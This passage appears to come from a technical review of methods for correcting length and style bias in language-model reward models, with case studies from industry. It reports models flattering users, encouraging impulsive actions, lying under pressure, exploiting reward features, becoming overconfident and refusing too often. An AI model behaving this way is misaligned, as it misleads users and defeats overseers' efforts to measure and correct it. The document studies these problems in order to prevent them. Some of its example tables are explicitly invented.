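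It is less clear why the method works. The second term trains the reward model to score a bad response higher when the user adds a length limit that it happens to meet, even though the limit doesn't make the response any better. Most prompts contain no length limit, so the benefit for them has to come from a general change in how the reward model treats length. Rc-BT is easiest to justify for a chatbot whose users often specify a length, since it also improves the reward model's handling of those requests.

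### Subtracting the length trend

A developer who can't retrain the reward model can correct its scores instead. The simplest version estimates how much reward rises with length and subtracts that amount:

corrected reward = reward − slope × length

Suppose a response of 300 tokens scores 2.0 and another response to the same prompt, with 150 tokens, scores 1.7. Among ordinary responses, the reward rises by 0.3 per 100 tokens. The corrected scores are

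- longer response: 2.0 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.10
- shorter response: 1.7 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 1.25

The longer response led by 0.30 and now trails by 0.15. The new ranking is right if the extra 150 tokens are padding and the shorter response is clearer.

Suppose instead that the prompt is a math problem and those 150 tokens contain a step the student needs. The slope of 0.3 came from ordinary responses, where longer ones also tend to be more complete, so it includes the value of content like that step. If pairs with equal content show that length alone adds only 0.1 per 100 tokens, the developer should subtract 0.30 and 0.15. The complete response then still scores higher, at 1.70 to 1.55. Any slope above 0.2 per 100 tokens would reverse the order.

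If the starting model writes both responses equally often and β is 0.1, the best policy would include the step 82% of the time with the smaller slope and 18% of the time with the larger one. Developers should therefore estimate the slope from pairs of responses with equal content.

The relationship between length and reward may also be nonlinear. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. Reward rose steeply with length among short responses and more slowly among medium ones, while among long responses the relationship was weak and noisy. A linear correction fitted to short responses would therefore penalize long ones too heavily. They then retrained the reward model so that its scores no longer correlated with the network's predictions. On HH-RLHF, the retrained model was 71% accurate when the longer response was preferred and 67% accurate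 when the shorter one was, though overall accuracy fell by about two points. The gap between the two accuracies was much smaller than ODIN's, but the method requires retraining and again uses a correlation across prompts.

In 2024, Huang and colleagues proposed a length correction that works on reward models that are already trained. It fits a separate line around each length, so the relationship between length and reward can be curved. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compared this correction with a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character. The comparison used RM-Bench, which has an easy part, where the correct response has the more elaborate style, and a hard part, where the wrong response does.

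| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2B) | None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM (2B) | Fixed penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM (2B) | Fitted trend | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| FsfairX (8B) | None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX (8B) | Fixed penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX (8B) | Fitted trend | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

Correcting with the fitted trend made GRM almost equally accurate on both parts. The same correction changed FsfairX's strong preference for elaborate responses into a preference for plain ones. Its overall score didn't change, but a developer who looked only at the hard part would have seen a 30-point improvement.

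### Intervening on internal features

Counting tokens is a crude way to detect padding, and a reward model's internal activations may offer a better one. Fein and colleagues took pairs of correct solutions to the same problem, one concise and one wordy, and recorded the activations just before the final score. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is a direction p that represents wordiness. They then remove it from the activations h of every new response:

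corrected h = h − (p · h) p

In most reward models the score is a weighted sum of these activations, r = w · h, so the corrected score is r − (w · p)(p · h). This has the same form as subtracting a trend, but an internal measure of wordiness, p · h, replaces the token count, and the slope, w · p, depends on the reward model's own weights. If a reward model penalizes wordiness, w · p is negative and the correction raises the scores of long responses, so the method can also repair the newer reward models that overcorrected for length.

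The average size of the within-prompt correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04 across five reward models, a larger reduction than the fitted trend achieved. This test used 512 AlpacaEval prompts with 64 responses each. On math problems, the correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and best-of-64 accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 0.8 points.

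The direction depends on the examples that define it. For AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues built new directions from 293 other prompts instead of reusing the one from math problems. If the wordy examples also explain more, the direction will partly represent explanation, and removing it will also remove some of the reward for explaining. Some biases don't correspond to a single direction. When the researchers tried to remove a preference for agreeing with users, the reward models also became less likely to favor answers that agreed with users who were right, or got worse in other ways.

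Shinoda and colleagues correct for several style effects at once. They find the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks or words repeated from the prompt, and fix each one at its median value. This changed fewer than 2% of the neurons in GRM and fewer than 0.1% in FsfairX.

When GRM then labeled new preference pairs, it chose the response with more exclamation marks 61.9% of the time, down from 67.6%, and the longer response 51.7% of the time, down from 54.9%. Its preference for bold text hardly changed. FsfairX still chose the longer response 63% of the time, and its preference for bold text rose by a point. Policies trained on FsfairX's new labels did slightly better on AlpacaEval. One had a win rate of 51.2%, compared with 49.7% before. A smaller length bias can't explain this improvement, which is small enough to be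 due to chance.

Correcting only for length can leave other style effects in place or strengthen them. After training on labels from GRM with a length penalty, Gemma 2 averaged 0.66 exclamation marks per response, compared with 0.50 without the penalty. These numbers are small and come from a short test, but they are a reason to measure every style feature before and after a correction.

Deciding how much to correct for formatting also takes more thought than deciding how much to correct for length. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people favored structure as much as reward models did in their rewritten pairs, so removing all credit for lists would make the reward model less like the annotators. A developer should remove only the part of a style effect that isn't present in human preferences. Measuring that part requires human labels for each style feature, on pairs of responses with the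 same content.

### A length term in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so the correction has to go into the loss. Suppose the policy should maximize reward minus a penalty of α for each token, with the usual KL penalty. Solving for the reward as before gives r = β log(π/π₀) + α × length, plus a term that cancels. The loss becomes

−log σ(β log(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)) + α × (length of y₁ − length of y₂))

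When the preferred response is longer, the last term already explains part of the label, so training does less to make that response more likely. It does more when the preferred response is shorter. In the example with scores of 2.0 and 1.7, the longer response leads by 0.30. With α at 0.2 per 100 tokens, the 150-token difference accounts for the entire lead, and the best policy would produce the two responses in the same proportions as the starting model.

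Park and colleagues introduced length-regularized DPO, or R-DPO, in 2024. Cai and colleagues compared it with ordinary DPO and with a DPO version of their own method:

| Starting model | Average length: DPO | R-DPO | Rc-DPO | Wins against starting model: DPO | R-DPO | Rc-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Base | 517 | 583 | 208 | 33.5% | 40.4% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 261 | 235 | 228 | 28.4% | 34.2% | 44.6% |
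| Llama 3.1 8B Base | 436 | 466 | 202 | 46.3% | 49.1% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 248 | 216 | 205 | 42.5% | 42.6% | 64.3% |

R-DPO shortened responses from the two instruction-trained models but lengthened those from the two base models, which had the larger length problem. The comparison may be unfair to R-DPO, because Cai and colleagues used the recommended settings instead of choosing α for each model. But sensitivity to α is still a drawback, because DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, and the developer finds out how long the policy's own responses will be only after training it. R-DPO's length term also applies the same penalty per token on every prompt, the uniform treatment that Bu and colleagues warn about.

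### Choosing a method

If equal-content pairs show a slope close to zero, the developer should not correct for length. If a correction is needed, the developer should check accuracy separately on pairs where the longer response is better and on pairs where the shorter one is better. The developer should then train a small policy, because a correction can pass its own test and still fail in training.

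| Method | What it needs | What it assumes | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation instructions | New labels and some padded test pairs | Annotators can recognize padding | Before collecting data |
| Counterfactual pairs | A language model to rewrite responses; human checks on a sample | Rewriting changes only length or only content | When retraining a reward model on existing data |
| Prompt-dependent length score | Retraining | The labels show where length is useful | When prompts vary widely and the labels are careful |
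| Separate heads (ODIN) | Retraining, but no new data | Quality doesn't correlate with length | As a cheap baseline, with within-prompt tests afterward |
| Length-conditioned training (Rc-BT) | Prompts with added length limits; retraining | Learning to follow limits also reduces bias on other prompts | When users often ask for a specific length |
| Trend subtraction | Scores and lengths; equal-content pairs to set the slope | Length has the same effect on every prompt | When retraining is impossible and the bias is simple |
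| Feature intervention | Access to activations; a few hundred contrasting pairs | One direction or a few neurons carry the bias | When a finished reward model favors or penalizes wordiness |
| Length term in DPO | A value for α, found by training several policies | Each token deserves the same penalty | When there is no separate reward model |

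## Checking the trained model

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on existing responses, but a policy trained on it will write new ones. Penalizing length makes short responses more common, along with traits that tend to accompany them, such as fewer caveats. Some of these changes make a chatbot worse, and a test for length bias can't detect them. To find them, the developer has to train a policy on the corrected reward, or approximate training with best-of-N sampling, and examine the responses.

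### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues use the term *reward bias substitution* for a correction that stops a policy from exploiting one feature of the reward but leads it to exploit another. They produced an example by training Llama 3.2 3B with Skywork's Llama 8B reward model and subtracting λ from the reward for every 100 tokens.

They used GRPO, which samples several responses to each prompt from the policy (four here) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. For each of three values of λ, they trained four policies with different random seeds.

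| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (free-form answers) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

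For the last three rows, each policy answered 1,000 trivia questions and gave the probability that each answer was right. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points without the penalty to 43 points with the strongest one. Higher confidence accounted for four of those 19 points, and lower accuracy for the other 15. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed both changes.

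The runs differed only in λ and the seed, so the penalty caused the drop in accuracy. Why it did so is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues point out that reward models tend to score confident wording higher, and that a length penalty discourages the caveats that make a response sound less confident. But they did not test whether confidence had a larger effect on the reward once they penalized length.

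The experiment was also small, with one policy model of 3 billion parameters, one reward model and one set of prompts. With four seeds, the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the strongest penalty ran from 29% to 52%, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

The experiment also had little length bias to correct. Without a penalty, responses grew by only 12 tokens, although a 256-token limit during training may have prevented more growth. The strongest penalty made responses shorter than the starting model's. The weaker penalty returned length roughly to its starting level, with a drop in accuracy small enough that it could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence against an excessive penalty than against one that only cancels the growth.

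Other features could also take the place of length. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Miao and colleagues in which policies trained with a length penalty still got worse late in training, apparently because they refused too often. Lamparth and colleagues also analyzed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, so favoring short responses might also favor flattery. In the GRPO experiment, the policies did not become significantly more likely to abandon an answer when a user questioned it, but the starting model already changed 72% of its answers.

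### Why a fixed test set is not enough

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that replaces it with another. This is true even if the developer knows the true quality of every response, because the effect of a correction depends on the starting model, and a fixed test set contains no information about which model the developer will train.

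In a version of their example, a reward model adds up measures of a response's length, confidence and true quality, each in standard deviations. The correction removes the length term. The three features are unrelated in the test set, but length may be correlated with the other two in a starting model's responses. If the features are normally distributed and β is 1, the correction lowers average length by one standard deviation. It also changes the average of each other feature by the negative of its correlation with length.

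| Starting model | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better, but overconfident |
| 3 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Bias replaced |
| 4 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrected |

The reward model, the correction and the test set are the same in every row, so the test scores are too. Adding more test responses or measuring more of their features would not make the scores differ between rows.

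The theorem shows that such cases exist but not that they are common, and test scores still carry some information. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with PPO training results. With correlations of this size, test scores are good enough for rejecting a poor reward model but not for approving a correction.

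A developer can partly get around the theorem by drawing the test responses from the starting model and weighting each one by exp(reward/β). This estimates, without any training, what the best policy would write. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors responses that the starting model rarely writes, and those are often the ones that reveal a problem.

### Published corrections under the same test

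Huang and colleagues' fitted-trend correction shows how misleading a fixed test can be. It cut the pooled correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size of the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.096 on GSM8K. After the correction, most of the reward models favored short responses on AlpacaEval, while all five favored long ones on GSM8K.

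Lamparth and colleagues then had each reward model choose the best of 64 responses. With the correction, average accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.1% to 61.2%, mostly because of the Allen Institute for AI's reward model, which fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. On AlpacaEval, the corrected choices did significantly worse than the uncorrected ones for two reward models and significantly better for two others, though all the differences were under two points. These effects are small, and tuning the correction might have helped, since the researchers used the same default strength for every reward model. But the pooled correlation did not show which reward models would get worse.

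They also surveyed 30 published works on reducing reward biases and found none with enough evidence to show that a method had removed a bias without creating another:

- In five, quality fell in at least one setting. These include the balanced data of Singhal and colleagues and the length-regularized version of DPO. For two of the five, the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests.
- Twelve reported better policies but did not measure enough other features to rule out a substitution. ODIN and the methods of Kim, Zhao, Cai and their colleagues are in this group.
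- Thirteen did not isolate or measure the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's responses.

The papers on 25 of the methods leave open whether those methods work. The standard is demanding, and no list of features can be complete. One audit found that the reward model used in the GRPO experiment gave higher scores to responses with triple spaces between words, which few developers would think to check. But confidence is an obvious feature to measure after penalizing length, and none of the 30 works measured it in a trained policy.

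### Llama 4 on LMArena

Large laboratories rarely publish experiments like these, so outsiders learn about their reward problems mostly from incidents. In April 2025, Meta released the open model Llama 4 Maverick. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta's announcement, advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, which came from an "experimental chat version" rather than the model people could download.

In a statement quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (2025), LMArena responded that Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. The model's responses in these were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then added the downloadable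 version, which ranked 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta told The Verge it tests different versions of its models.

Meta's customization and the different style are well documented, but the role of annotators is not. Meta says it trained Maverick with fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO, but doesn't say who supplied the preference labels or how the chat version's training differed. The claim that style explains the gap in rank is also an inference. LMArena's voters tend to prefer formatted responses, but the chat version may also have given better answers. Someone could test this by rewriting its responses in a plain style and having people compare them with the downloadable model's.

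Whatever the cause, a public ranking is no longer an independent test once a developer has tuned a model to do well in it.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

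The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including new ways of using memory, fresher data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift.

A small change in how a developer weights two rewards can have this effect. In an invented example, a flattering response scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the primary reward but 0.5 higher on a reward from user ratings. The flattering response trails by 0.05 overall if the user reward has a weight of 0.5, but leads by 0.10 if the weight is 0.8. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that writes both responses equally often, the best policy would flatter 38% of the time at the lower weight and 73% at the higher one.

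OpenAI released the model after its standard evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and decided to trust the users. The users' response was weak evidence because OpenAI measured it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had added to the reward. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably also reward it in a trial.

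OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it has not published an experiment that removes one change at a time. The incident also provides little evidence about paid annotators, because a thumbs-up rates a single response and comes from a user who chose to rate it, usually in their own conversation. OpenAI does not mention length or formatting as a cause.

OpenAI noted in its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that a single default could not capture every preference. That is true, but it is a separate problem, because encouraging impulsive decisions would be harmful even if every user liked it.

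### Later cases

xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025. According to *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company used AI reasoning models as reward models to improve qualities such as style, personality and helpfulness. In blind comparisons, xAI's users preferred the new model to the previous one 64.78% of the time. The new model also ranked first on LMArena, where Grok 4 had ranked 33rd.

The figures in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published the same day, were less favorable. In one test, a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. Grok 4 accepted the wrong answer 7% of the time, compared with 19% for Grok 4.1 when it reasoned before responding and 23% when it did not. In a test that pressures models to lie, Grok 4 lied 43% of the time, and Grok 4.1 lied 49% of the time with reasoning and 46% without. xAI writes that it trained Grok 4.1 to be less sycophantic and that this worked,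 so the sycophancy rate might otherwise have been higher. The company does not say what caused the increase. The new style rewards are an obvious possible cause, but Grok 4.1 differed from Grok 4 in other ways too.

The best-documented case of a reward changing a model's style is in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Responses with the optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

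To find the cause, researchers compared responses to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", much like a within-prompt test for length. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy prompt, even though the reward applied only with it. Some of these responses then became training data for later models. GPT-5.5 had already begun training when OpenAI found the cause, so it also tended to mention goblins and gremlins, although it never offered the Nerdy personality.

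This evidence is much stronger than the evidence that annotators caused ChatGPT's overuse of "delve", because OpenAI could examine the reward itself. But OpenAI does not say whether people or AI supplied the judgments behind that reward, so the case shows how a style preference spreads but not whose it was. The spread also means that developers should test a corrected reward on prompts unrelated to the ones it was designed for.

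### A release check

Before releasing a model trained on a corrected reward, the developer should compare it with a policy trained the same way on the uncorrected reward. Comparing it only with the starting model would mix the effects of the correction with those of the rest of training. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with at least two starting models from different families. One of them should be the model the developer plans to release.

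The developer can begin with best-of-N, which takes the least compute, by sampling 64 responses to each prompt once and using each version of the reward model to select the best. However, best-of-N can select only responses that the starting model already writes, and it ignores how far apart their scores are. If a correction also halves the differences between scores, policy training will behave as if β had doubled. The new policy may then look less biased only because it has learned less. The developer should therefore record the standard deviation of the rewards before and after the correction, and confirm the best-of-N results with short training runs. These runs need several seeds, since the accuracy of Lamparth and colleagues' policies was uncertain even with four.

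The table shows invented results from such a test. In the fourth row, a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question. The last row uses questions that require a written answer because multiple-choice accuracy did not reveal the problem in the GRPO experiment.

| Measure | Model 1, uncorrected | Model 1, corrected | Model 2, uncorrected | Model 2, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 310 | 220 | 290 | 215 |
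| Responses with lists or headings | 62% | 60% | 55% | 71% |
| Average stated confidence | 78% | 79% | 80% | 86% |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 14% | 14% | 12% | 19% |
| Free-form answers correct | 61% | 62% | 64% | 57% |

The correction works well for model 1. For model 2 it reduces length by about as much, but the policy becomes more confident, more heavily formatted, more likely to agree with mistakes and less accurate. A developer who tested only model 1 would have approved the correction for both.

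The next step for model 2 is to try weaker corrections, such as subtracting a quarter, half or three-quarters of the length trend. If one improves accuracy over the uncorrected policy, the full correction went too far. If none does, the correction is probably removing something useful, and the developer needs a different method. Any AI judge in these tests should be unrelated to the reward model and use different instructions, or it may approve the same mistakes.

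The developer should also decide in advance which results would block the release. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behavior, even if the only evidence of a problem is testers' impressions and the user trials look good.

Finally, people should compare the new model's responses with the current model's, without knowing which is which. They should not be the annotators who labeled the training data, because the reward model has already learned those annotators' tastes, and some should come from a different vendor. This comparison can't replace the separate tests for accuracy and flattery, since new annotators may enjoy flattery as much as GPT-4o's users did.

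The developer should split the results by group. Suppose 40 people from each of two groups make ten comparisons each, and the new model wins 58% of the time in group 1 and 47% in group 2. Reporting only the overall win rate of 52.5% would make the new model look slightly better for everyone. If individuals' preferences vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the 11-point gap between the groups has a standard error of about 4.8 points, so it is probably not due to chance. Before releasing one model to both groups, the developer should read the responses that group 2 rejected and find out what they have in common.
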